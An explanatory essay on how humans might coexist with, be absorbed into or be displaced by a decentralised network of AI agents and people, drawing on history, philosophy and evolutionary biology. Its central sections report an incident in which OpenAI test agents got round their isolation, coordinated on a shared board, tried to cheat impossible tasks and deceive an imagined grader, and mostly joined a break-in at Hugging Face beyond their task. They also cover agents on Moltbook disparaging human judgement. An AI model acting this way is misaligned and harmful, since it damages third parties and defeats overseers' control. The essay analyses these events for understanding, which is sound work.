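# Could humans coexist with, be absorbed by or be outcompeted by a distributed networked intelligence?

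## What is a distributed networked intelligence, and what could become of people beside one?

A distributed networked intelligence is a large network of computers, AI systems and possibly people that solves problems and makes decisions without a single centre. The internet and the AI systems now running on it are at most an early form of one. Since the nineteenth century, writers have asked what would happen to people if machines took over much of the world's thinking and deciding. Their three main answers are that people live beside the network, become parts of it, or lose out to it.

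The physical part is data centres, which are warehouses full of computers. They run AI models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text and other data how to produce text, computer code and plans. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, ordinary automation carries out a fixed plan, whereas an agent makes its own plan and then carries it out. For example, a chatbot might list flights to Lisbon, while an agent could compare them, book one and move a dentist's appointment that clashes with it.

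Agents also exchange messages with one another. *What a group of AI agents talked about*, in The Indian Express, reports that AI companies split large assignments among several agents and that consumers have begun to use agents to answer email and book travel. It also describes a dinner in New York for 22 technology founders and investors, during which 14 of their agents held a discussion in a chat room. The organiser, unsure what the agents might do, limited them to half an hour and forbade links. More than a million firms have adopted the business agents that Meta offers on its messaging services, according to *Mark Zuckerberg želi milijarde AI agenata*, on the Croatian news site tportal. People still type the requests, approve the payments, repair the cooling pumps, and trade on markets where some of the other parties are programs.

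Nobody has a good count of how much of the traffic belongs to agents. One figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Inc. Russia reports that agents there process a seven-day average of 7.3 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against 1.4 trillion for people, and that they first overtook people on 6 February 2026. The fivefold gap overstates what the agents do, because more than 85% of their tokens are old context that a model rereads at each step. Excluding that context leaves at most about 1.1 trillion tokens, fewer than the people's raw total, though that total presumably includes some rereading too. The figures also cover only one platform, and an investor in that platform published them.

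Such a network is "distributed" because no one part runs the rest. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen describes a system that no individual, organisation or machine controls, and whose intelligence comes from interactions between its parts. This is a definition rather than a finding, since companies own the data centres and can switch off their own machines. But owning the parts may not help much in predicting what the whole will do. Researchers at Google DeepMind are studying what could happen when millions of agents operate at once, as the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *O Google DeepMind está preocupado* (2026). They are concerned that each agent could follow its own rules while all of them together produced something nobody had planned, much as traders do in a financial market.

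### A network that includes people, and a network that could run without them

The term "distributed networked intelligence" can mean two different things, and writers often shift between the two. One is a network that includes people as working parts, such as Heylighen's "global brain", which he defines as the people of the planet together with the computers, stores of knowledge and communication links that connect them. The other is a hypothetical network of machines that would keep running if all people stopped contributing to it.

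If everyone stayed at home for a year, a network that includes people as working parts would fail, probably quite soon, for lack of fuel, spare parts and anyone to ask it questions, while a network that could run without people would keep going. Today's network would clearly fail. Much of the hopeful writing assumes that this will stay true and much of the fearful writing assumes that it won't, so both depend heavily on whether a network that needs people could become one that doesn't.

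### From Butler's letter to Metaman

The English writer Samuel Butler raised that possibility in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Charles Darwin had recently explained the variety of living things by *natural selection*, in which organisms pass on some of their differences and the variants that leave more offspring become common. Butler suggested that machines are selected in a similar way by their usefulness to people, who keep and improve the designs that serve them and drop the rest. Watches, for example, might one day replace clocks entirely. Machines could keep improving this way without any ambition of their own, as long as people kept choosing better ones.

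Butler expected machines to become supreme and to treat people as people treat horses and dogs. People would be well looked after, and probably more comfortable than before. He expected this kindness because machines would need human beings to build, feed and repair them. Butler partly saw the flaw in this reasoning. He wrote that the production of new machines would always remain in human hands, but a few sentences later he wrote that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, since people had every interest in supplying them. That would remove his reason for expecting kindness. The letter is playful (a footnote finds a rudimentary organ on the bowl of a tobacco pipe), and it closes with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler added that if readers thought this impossible, it only proved that their servitude had already begun.

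The best-known versions from the 1930s and 1940s were far more hopeful and had people at the centre. The novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone could consult. In a passage that Heylighen quotes, Wells hoped it would dissolve human conflict into unity. People would do the thinking in his scheme, using the equipment only to store and retrieve information.

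Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, gave the name *noosphere*, from the Greek for mind, to a layer of thought that he believed was forming around the planet. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), he wrote that all the machines on earth, including the new electronic computers, were coming to form a single network. He welcomed the unemployment that machines caused. He argued that industry that runs without labour would free people for research, just as a body that digests without attention leaves a person free to think, and he expected research to become humanity's main function. His argument assumes that research will continue to need people.

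Teilhard de Chardin also addressed the worry about freedom. He answered that joining with others enlarges a person's powers, as in a team or between two lovers, provided that people unite out of sympathy. He conceded that where they merely mesh like gear-wheels, their activities cancel out or become mechanical, and he thought this happened all too often. His reassurance therefore depends on which sort of union the network brings about. He trusted a general tendency of evolution towards greater consciousness to settle that, and said little about who would run the machinery.

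In *Metaman* (1993), the biologist Gregory Stock described civilisation and its technology as one living being, with trade and transport as its circulation and telecommunications as its nerves. Publishers Weekly called the book "supremely optimistic". Stock put humanity at the "core and soul" of this being, according to Kirkus Reviews, though he also held that individual privacy would give way to its need for data. The roboticist Hans Moravec reviewed the book in *Mankind Unified, Transcended* and agreed with nearly all of it, but rejected the place it gave to people. He thought, without complaint, that the being Stock described could outgrow the people in it. Humans in their present form would not stay competitive as components for long, he argued, because automation was already squeezing them out of productive work. They could hope for a comfortable retirement or rebuild themselves into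 something more useful.

Accounts of a distributed networked intelligence have shifted partly from hope to fear, but some early ones were dark and some recent ones are hopeful. *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, by the historian Thomas Moynihan, recounts a 1912 French novel by Gaston de Pawlowski in which worldwide exchange hardens, without anyone noticing, into a kind of organism that rules people and that they exist to feed, though it is not conscious. The plot resembles a present-day argument, *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence as they are replaced step by step in the economy, culture and government, without any revolt by machines. Lionel Britton's play *Brain* (1930) shows people losing all autonomy to a giant mechanical brain in the Sahara, an outcome Britton favoured. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who admired Britton, objected that a brain governs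 its body as an autocrat, and asked whether anyone supposes that hair and nails like being cut. More recently, Last (2020), in *Global Brain*, suggests that a self-organising intelligence of people and machines may bring more cooperation and abundance.

### Telling the three outcomes apart

*Coexistence* means that people persist beside the network with lasting influence over their own affairs. Butler's well-kept horses and dogs would not qualify, because comfort alone does not give them that influence. *Absorption* means that people persist as parts of a larger unit that they do not direct. Moynihan's example from biology is mitochondria, which supply energy inside human cells and descend from free-living bacteria. *Displacement* means that people lose income, influence or the means of life because machines outcompete them.

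People can lose influence through either absorption or displacement. The difference is whether the network still operates through people.

Imagine a town where agents run the hospital, the bank and the power grid. They draw up the surgeons' rotas, decide on loans, and match the supply of electricity to demand. They also trade with one another, so the hospital's agent buys power in advance from the grid's agent, with credit from the bank's. Suppose this works well, with shorter queues and fewer power cuts than before. The townspeople could still be coexisting with this network, absorbed by it or outcompeted by it.

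Under coexistence, the residents can make decisions that the agents would not have made, and those decisions last. The agents recommend closing the maternity ward because it loses money, but the council votes to keep it, and five years later it is still open. A shopkeeper turned down by the bank can appeal to a person with the power to reverse the decision. Once a year the engineers run the grid by hand for a weekend, perhaps badly, but they keep the power on.

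Absorption could look rather pleasant. In an absorbed town, everyone has work, because the system needs nurses and electricians for physical tasks, and residents to supply data and occasional judgements. The bank lends readily to anyone who will train for a job that the hospital or the grid cannot fill. The council still meets, but it chooses among options that agents have drafted, and when the maternity ward closes, nobody can find out why or reopen it. The hospital and the grid would stop if the people walked out, but the whole town would stop if the agents did.

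Under displacement, the services keep working but increasingly serve customers other than the residents. Agents have taken over most of the paid work, so fewer residents can afford the hospital. The bank's best customers are companies that agents run. A data centre outbids households for electricity. Nobody evicts the residents or means them any harm, but they fall behind on their bills and move away, and the grid can keep running without them.

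In practice, these outcomes would overlap. A surgeon might keep a real say in how a hospital is run in the same year that a loan officer loses both job and influence, and a town could be absorbed first and displaced later. Even if the network kept people because they were useful, they might be partners with bargaining power, components, or something closer to livestock.

### Control, dependence and incentives

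Which outcome a writer predicts turns largely on what he or she assumes about three things, and Butler's letter already contains them all.

Control is a matter of who can correct the system. *Formal authority*, the right to decide, is different from *effective control*, the practical ability to understand, change or stop what happens. The town council may have every legal right to dismiss the agents that run the grid, but it cannot use that right if no engineer remembers how to balance the load. Butler's closing taunt, that people can no longer destroy the machines, is about effective control and would hold even if the law had never changed.

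Dependence is how much one side would lose if the other withdrew, and it can run in both directions. A town that cannot manage without its agents is in a weak position, but less weak if the agents also cannot manage without the town. Butler's case for kind treatment rested entirely on people being needed. Being needed gives people some protection even where they have lost control, so it matters a great deal whether a network needs them. How much protection it gives is less clear, because people depend on sheep but still kill them for food.

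The system's incentives are what its owners, its customers or the market reward it for. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told investors that within five years billions of people will probably have a personal agent that works only on their behalf, tportal reports. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, but the agents he described would be rewarded for serving their users. On a platform called iLands, by contrast, agents have to earn the money that pays for their own computing. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för "överlevnad"*, describes one agent, Wren, that emailed a local newspaper on Long Island to offer a 700-word article for 75 dollars. By September 2026, 173 agents had gone dormant because their funds had run out, a small number next to the more than 89,000 that the company counted on the platform in early October. For this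 to amount to natural selection, the agents that earned well would also have to leave more copies of themselves. For now, an agent like Wren can earn only by offering something that a person will pay for. If its customers were other agents, it would be rewarded for serving them.

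## Could a network with no centre act as one intelligence?

A network can solve problems without being an agent, meaning something that pursues goals. The price of wheat reflects more information than any one trader has, yet the wheat market has no goal. A network with no centre could likewise be very clever as a whole while only its parts had goals. People would probably find such a network easier to live beside, since it would have no overall purpose to defend against them.

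Four features would count towards treating many systems as one agent: a shared memory, a division of labour, goals that outlast any member, and the ability to correct members that stray. All four can arise without a leader.

Gardeners might share an allotment with no chairman and a notebook in the shed. They write down what they planted and when the slugs came, so the notebook holds more than any of them remembers. One gardener notices that the beans are dry and waters them two weeks in a row, and soon everyone leaves the watering to her. When the couple who planted the pear trees move away, newcomers read the notebook and keep pruning the trees. When a man takes other people's raspberries, the others complain until he stops.

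AI agents could organise in much the same way. Any place where one agent can leave text for another can serve as the notebook. An agent that reads it can take on a job nobody is doing, continue one whose owner has shut down, adopt the rules that earlier messages seem to follow, and object when another agent breaks them.

People can act together without sharing a goal. When rain starts on a crowded beach, everyone runs for the same café. From the air this might look like a plan, but each person only wants to keep dry. Ten people carrying an injured swimmer up the steps do share a goal. The difference shows when helping takes effort, because the carriers keep going even when their arms ache, whereas each runner stops on reaching the awning.

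### Megasystems and societies of minds

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) argues that separate commercial AI services could organise themselves into something larger, which she calls a *megasystem*. Her argument starts from business incentives. A company that owns a search engine, an email service and a map earns more if they share data and work well together, and it increasingly needs general-purpose AI to connect them. A government that watches its population has a similar reason to connect its cameras to its other sources of data. Each owner therefore builds a tightly linked cluster.

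These clusters interact on the open internet. Rival organisations built them, often to compete, and some users are trying to subvert them. Schneider expects *weak emergence*, in which the parts together produce behaviour that nobody would have expected from the rules governing them. The services might form alliances or hostile camps, and no company or government would have authority over all of them. She predicts that even specialists will struggle to say where such a network begins and ends, because a single app can feed several networks that each use its data differently, and some participants may be hidden.

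The business incentives are real, and systems that nobody has tested together do surprise people. The argument is weaker where it moves from surprising behaviour to an agent with goals. Traffic jams are also weakly emergent, and they have no goals. Schneider suggests that a very advanced system might resemble a flock of birds, an economy or the World Wide Web, none of which is obviously an agent. In one of her examples, OpenAI's agents learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage over the other team in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, but the designers had chosen the teams and the rewards. She allows that a "leashed" version could stay under one organisation's control, and she finds it difficult to tell whether a global brain already exists. If nobody can find a network's edges, proving that it is an agent will be about as hard as disproving it.

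Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that it was a mistake to expect a single artificial mind, because intelligence has always come from many points of view interacting. They cite their own work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produced what reads like an argument among several speakers who question and check one another, although nobody had trained them to do so. The researchers then strengthened this pattern and concluded that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems.

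Evans and colleagues find examples of collective intelligence in history. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. Corporations and states act in ways that no individual member fully controls. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people and agents to combine in a similar way.

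All three work in a Google research team, so they have some stake in an optimistic picture, but their general point seems right. Intelligence without a centre is common. It may not amount to an agent, though, because corporations and states owe much of their unity to written rules about who decides and who answers for the decision. Evans and colleagues think AI agents would need comparable institutions, including some that check others, so they don't seem to expect large numbers of clever agents to produce good order on their own.

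### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents organised themselves without being asked to, and left a written record of it. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

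The fullest account of how the agents behaved is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include each agent's *chain of thought*, the running notes a model writes before it acts. The investigators rely mostly on these notes when they describe what an agent believed or wanted.

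OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw, and was supposed to work alone. The test designers estimated that some 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on an impossible task began looking for ways to cheat. Late on 8 July, one of them, which called itself PHASEONE10841, left a request for help in a shared store of software packages, where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

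The agents used the store as a shared notebook, where they posted questions, results, warnings and several thousand files. When one agent tried a risky experiment on its own machine and never reported back, others posted warnings not to repeat it. The next morning a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and left the research to it.

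This successor divided up the work by sending hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those issued on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. But other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and some members specialised in parts of the attack.

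The agents also developed rules. An agent could post HOLD to ask the others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a plan. In one case the agent responsible for a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was allowed to write the file. It looked up what an earlier agent had done, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. Elsewhere the rules worked badly. One agent, for example, gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them.

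The agents' corrections mostly protected the group's projects, and seldom the limits that people had set. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. One agent refused, calling the attack malicious. In another case, an agent considered emailing a researcher for access to a dataset but worried that this would be manipulative. It asked the board for consent, and ethical objections stopped the plan.

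The agents may have acted for separate reasons rather than a shared goal, since most could expect to gain something themselves. The investigators had AI systems classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about how the test was marked or access to the marking program, which might help them cheat. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. Nobody checked these classifications closely.

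But some agents also made sacrifices for the group. The group could learn something useful from certain experiments only if an agent risked failing its own task, so recruiters looked for volunteers. One agent promised to take part, writing "We should obey collective", then tried to delay by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, and it seems to have agreed, though the investigators could not confirm that it went through with the experiment. Recruiters usually picked agents that had little budget left or expected to fail anyway, so the sacrifice was often small, but an agent that cared only about its own score would not have made it.

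Despite this organisation, the agents were wrong about what mattered most, which was how their work would be marked. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they held back because they believed that the marking program would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have handed in the answers and got full marks. Instead they spent days trying to deceive the imagined check, and PHASEONE10841 passed the mistake to its successor along with its notes. The group did drop some false ideas, such as a theory about why their machines kept restarting, when other agents reported counterexamples. Beliefs about the marking were much harder to test, because an agent shut down once it had handed in its work.

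### How long people took to trace it

The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI published its first statement on 21 July, and the detailed reports followed on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. OpenAI found out almost by accident that it was responsible. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison pieced together the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. In his account, OpenAI asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

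Agents had been using unofficial message boards during training since May, as OpenAI said in that talk, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, and on 6 July it replaced the store, which erased the messages in it. The tests restarted the next day, and within about 24 hours a new set of agents was exchanging messages again, so the first board was probably not a fluke.

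Wijk and colleagues had the records but could not read them all, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. They found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. OpenAI also set the review period, which ended on 13 July, although the intrusion into its own systems continued after that. Schneider's worry about finding a network's edges looks reasonable, since one company had trouble finding them among its own agents.

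### A social order without a ruler

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) interprets the same incident as the formation of a social order, which he calls "the Board" to distinguish it from the message board that stored the text. Agents copied a habit because others had it, which strengthened the habit until later agents encountered it as a rule. Similarly, a queue exists only because people stand in it, but anyone who arrives late has to go to the back.

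Grinbaum thinks the Board was more than a crowd because nobody designed it, it outlasted individual agents, it contained different roles, and agents treated its requests as reasons to act. He does not go as far as calling it an agent in the way that a company is one, because its membership kept changing, it had no settled way of making decisions, and there was no way for anyone to hold it responsible.

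The lack of a decision procedure seems the most serious of these gaps. A company can reverse a decision for all its staff at once, whereas an agent trying to change the Board's direction could only post a message, with no guarantee that enough others would follow it.

Grinbaum also warns against telling the story too neatly. The first message on the main board was a plea for help, and the busiest coordinator was not the main organiser of the attack. Yet journalists soon wrote of a "swarm" and a "hive mind", and readers tend to look for a leader and a founding moment. Grinbaum argues that if readers blame the collective, they may pay less attention to the people who designed and supervised the tests. His own account relies on excerpts that AI systems helped select, and he grants that nobody knows how representative they are.

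### What agents say about humans on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment. It might be a good place for a collective to form, since its posts are a memory that every agent can read. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) studied an archive of about 1.08 million posts and 1.11 million comments by 103,408 agents, which they exported in April 2026. They searched for sentences that generalise about humans, found 17,343 candidates, and used the language model GPT-5.1 to classify them.

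Sentences judged humans on their competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality in 5,248 cases. About 73% of these judgements were negative, and 68.5% of them were about competence. The usual complaint was that humans are slow, unreliable or limited in what they can think through. Xu and colleagues also report a lower negative rate, 40–46% in each ten-day period. That rate may include purely descriptive sentences, most of which were neutral.

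These rates apply only to sentences the search picked out because they generalised about humans. These sentences came from 14,729 posts, about 1.4% of those in the archive. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search left out sentences that mention only "people", a word agents on Moltbook often use for one another. Still, most posts were about other things. Xu and colleagues worry that repeating such claims could teach agents to treat human judgement as a weak check on their work. That could happen without the agents forming a collective, if each one picked up the attitude from what it read.

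There is little sign of a collective on Moltbook. Xu and colleagues tested whether its communities responded more warmly to regular members than to outsiders, as human communities online often do, and found no consistent pattern. An author's visibility explained the responses better than membership did. They also cite a study by Holtz that found the agents' interactions structurally shallow.

People also set up the agents on Moltbook and can tell them what to post, so a sentence mocking human slowness may be an owner's joke. Xu and colleagues sorted the sentences by content, not by who prompted them.

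### Could something simpler explain the incident?

Human prompting explains less of what happened in OpenAI's tests. The instructions limited each agent to the specified flaw, and nobody told it to join a group. But people created the conditions by running so many agents at once, giving some of them budgets that lasted for days, reducing the safeguards and including impossible tasks. One researcher also told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain why they accepted assignments so readily, but the question was outside the scope of the investigation.

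Shared training is a stronger rival explanation. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and copies may do the same thing without coordinating. Some of the record fits this. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, and agents often understood cryptic messages at once. Similarity probably made organising easier, but it cannot explain the handovers and assignments, in which one agent acted on information that only another had.

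It also limits what we can learn from the incident about Schneider's megasystem, which could join services from rival companies. The other 5% or so of the agents were copies of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI made that model too.

The agents may also have been imitating fiction. They wrote of "the collective" and of sacrifice, and one asked another whether it accepted "permadeath", a term from video games. Language models are trained on many stories about hive minds. Grinbaum agrees that the agents took their vocabulary from human writing, and does not assume that their notes reveal what caused their behaviour. The possibility of imitation is a good reason to doubt claims about the agents' motives but a weaker reason to doubt that they were organised, because an agent that hands out work in imitation of a manager still gets the work done.

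Finally, the coordination may have been short-lived. The investigators followed the main board only from 8 to 13 July, and many human groups organise for a weekend and then dissolve. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. By then all eleven agents identified as the attack's main coordinators had gone. The investigators think some outside process probably shut the agents down, so nobody knows whether the group would have held together. But the messages remained, and after 13 July a later set of agents found the board and began signing their own messages in the same way. Entries run to at least 19 July.

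## Could people become parts of it, by drift or by choice?

The agents in OpenAI's tests formed a group with no people in it. People might drift into a larger network by relying on it a little more each year, or they might choose to join it, for example by connecting their brains to computers.

### Heylighen's superorganism

*The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) gives a detailed and hopeful account of the drift. A *superorganism* is a living system made up of organisms, such as a beehive. Heylighen argues that world society is becoming more like one, or at least that it helps to think of society this way. His test for life is self-production, meaning that a living thing keeps making its own parts, as a cell does when it rebuilds its molecules. Society does something similar, because people raise children with the help of houses and tractors, and make houses and tractors with the help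 of other people and machines. Society doesn't need to have offspring to count as alive on this view, just as a person without children is still alive.

Only the whole world passes his test properly. A country imports people, goods and ideas, so it does not make all of its own parts, and neither does a company or a family.

Heylighen expects people to become freer and more varied as the superorganism becomes more tightly connected. He thinks markets distribute control, hierarchies are declining, and individuals and organisations are gaining autonomy. In his view, comparing society to a body sounds totalitarian mainly because people picture bodies as run from the top. Biologists now describe bodies as self-organising, with much of their intelligence coming from free interaction among the parts. In *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, a shorter statement of the model on Principia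 Cybernetica Web, he likens people to the cells of sponges and slime moulds, which can live alone or together. He leaves open whether integration will produce one "super-being" or merely many enhanced individuals.

The prediction about diversity is plausible, since a city can keep dozens of piano tuners in work while a village of 300 people can't keep one. But it offers little reassurance, because a human body also contains hundreds of kinds of cell. People's freedom depends on whether they can refuse a role, change it or leave. A sponge cell can do this, but a liver cell can't. Heylighen's model also gives society an immune system, made up of the police, the courts and the army, which acts against internal renegades as well as invaders. He does not think of this as oppressive, but it is easy to imagine an oppressive version.

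History gives him some support. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) cites David Graeber and David Wengrow, who argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, ran sophisticated social systems without much control from above. So a large and complicated society can leave its members fairly free. But the residents of those cities still did all the thinking, and it is less clear that people would stay as free if machines did most of it.

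### The biologists' test

Evolutionary biologists use a stricter standard than self-production. They ask whether natural selection could act on the whole, as it does on a beehive. This requires wholes that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Hives differ from one another and give rise to new hives, and a new hive resembles its parent because its members descend from a single queen. A hive that stores honey well therefore tends to leave more hives that do the same. Anything that meets this standard is an *evolutionary individual*.

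New kinds of evolutionary individual have appeared only a few times. Genes joined into chromosomes, cells joined into bodies, and two microbes joined to form the complex cell from which animals and plants descend. Biologists call such an event an *evolutionary transition in individuality*. After such a transition, things that could once reproduce independently reproduce only inside something larger (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*).

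The standard matters to people because selection on a whole changes its parts. If human groups multiplied as hives do, the groups that spread would be those whose members served the group best, whether or not this was good for the members. People could lose freedom with each generation without anyone intending it. A society that persists without multiplying may be oppressive, but this process would not make it steadily more so.

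Human societies mostly fail the test because they do not leave offspring societies in the way that hives leave offspring hives (Rainey 2023, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*). One society may expand and replace another, but Rainey compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of the United Kingdom, rather than to reproduction. Heylighen suggests that Britain's colonies in North America and Australia may be an exception, as offspring that inherited its language and customs.

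A few such cases would not convince McShea (2023). In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, he accepts that societies sometimes reproduce, but argues that they mostly grow or merely last. Societies often outcompete others this way, just as a stand of aspen that spreads quickly over a hillside replaces its slower neighbours without leaving any offspring. McShea doubts that growth and persistence can build the intricate adaptations of a hive or a body, which take many rounds of reproduction with plenty of offspring to select among.

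McShea's other doubts concern what people are like as parts. They belong to many overlapping groups (his examples include a family, a tennis club, a county school board and Costco), so it is hard to say where one social unit ends and another begins. They can usually change what they do, whereas the parts of a highly integrated organism specialise permanently. Cells in such organisms also have fewer internal parts than single-celled creatures that live alone, and McShea finds little evidence of a comparable loss in humans. He calls these judgements impressionistic and doesn't claim that they rule out a transition.

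Yohay Carmel is more sympathetic to the idea of a human transition. According to Nejad Kourki, Carmel looks at the size of societies, how specialised their members are and how well they can survive alone. He traces six steps from bands of foragers to cities, kingdoms and empires, with a single global network as the last and most tentative. People today depend on one another more than foragers did, but Nejad Kourki replies that a society whose members cannot survive alone may still be unable to reproduce.

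That reply seems right, but people could still be absorbed into something that never had offspring. We can use the biologists' test to judge whether evolution would bind the parts more closely together over time.

### Red and green bacteria

Outside conditions can make a group reproduce before it can do so by itself. Rainey calls this *scaffolding*. He imagines a pond in which bacteria have used up most of the oxygen. Cells at the surface do better, but they need something to cling to, and reeds provide it. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat, which eventually grows too heavy and collapses. Cells from another mat then drift over and settle on the empty reed. The bacteria haven't changed, and the reeds only hold the mats up and keep them apart. Yet the mats now have offspring that resemble them, and longer-lasting mats leave more.

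Rainey also reports an experiment, carried out by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell, in which a laboratory routine took the place of the reeds. They used two versions of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in colour, one glowing red and the other green. They put equal amounts of both into each of the 60 central wells of a plastic plate, so that each well held a small community that looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities to reproduce and discarded the other 30. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and used each sample to start a new community in a fresh plate, which brought the number back to 60. They ran this cycle 35 times.

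In one version, the experimenters chose the 30 communities at random. Green cells grow faster than red ones, and by the end they had taken over everywhere. In the other, the experimenters chose the communities closest to an equal mix, and mixed, yellow communities survived. Competition between communities had overcome competition between cells, even though the cells had no tendency to cooperate and the only benefit of a balanced mixture was that the experimenters let it continue.

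The bacteria had not become a new organism, because the mixture lasted only as long as someone kept selecting for it. Rainey predicts that over more cycles the cells would evolve ways of maintaining it themselves, perhaps by sticking together or by responding to how crowded each colour had become. If one in ten new communities closely resembled its parent, and a mutation raised that to half, communities with the mutation would soon replace the rest. In mathematical models, this self-correction continues even after the modellers remove the scaffold.

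For people, the prediction matters more than the experimental result because it suggests that a temporary rule, whatever its purpose, could create a dependence that remains after the rule ends.

### An assistant that children inherit

Rainey applies the same reasoning to people and their phones. Phones already influence what people believe, whom they choose as partners, how they look after their health and what they buy. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device, and required parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and children would inherit both. If some combinations of person and AI left more descendants than others, those combinations would spread.

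The AI would not have to reproduce by itself, since copying its files would be enough. It would depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects selection to make people depend on it in return. He thinks this is far more likely than a transition among people alone. That would require something like a human queen bee, with everyone else serving her line, which he calls horrific.

Children inherit hammers too, but according to Rainey, an AI device differs from a hammer because it can learn from what its owner does and prompt the owner to do something else. He worries about who would control the inherited software, since a government or a religious group could use it to push behaviour in one direction for generations.

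In 2025 he and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, turned from personal devices to a worldwide network. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces a passage in which they imagine an AI system that spreads through human institutions, persists without copying itself and probably modifies its own code. The system learns from people and comes to shape them. Economic competition could help produce it, so nobody would need to plan the whole system.

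In one future that Rainey and Hochberg describe, people would supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the hub for information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Hochberg comments there that such a change need not be threatening, because many earlier transitions reduced the parts' autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life. But a stable whole benefits its parts only if they share in its gains. The two biologists want people to keep some control, and the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that they hope studying past transitions will help people steer this one.

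### Would any of this create a new individual?

Rainey (2026) argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that a persistent network would not by itself create a new evolutionary individual. Companies repeatedly retrain today's large language models, which accumulate improvements without having offspring. A network like this can change selection on people by affecting which of them do well and how many children they have, but it does not produce new networks with new people in them. It would come closer to creating a new evolutionary individual if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

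Rainey's 2026 paper describes two other routes that could go further. In one, AI systems start to reproduce and evolve by themselves, which would bring its own dangers, and then form partnerships with people. The partners' interests could diverge, so the partnership would need a way to punish or exclude cheats. The other route is the assistant that children inherit, which he considers the clearest candidate. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that he is setting out conditions for recognising such a transition, not predicting one.

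The human case looks weaker than the bacterial one because selection requires competing groups. The experiment had sixty competing communities, but there would be only one planetary network. Heylighen's superorganism has the same problem, since the only society he counts as fully self-producing is the whole world, which has no rivals. There would be rivals if the world contained several networks. Bownds takes Rainey and Hochberg to suggest something like this, with today's competition between cultures becoming a faster competition between combinations of culture and AI.

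Time is another difficulty. The bacteria went through 35 cycles in 70 days. Thirty-five human generations, at 25 to 30 years each, would take roughly a thousand years, and the law on inherited devices would have to stay in force for much of that time. AI companies replace their models within months, so a child who inherited her mother's assistant at birth would have a badly outdated one before she could talk to it.

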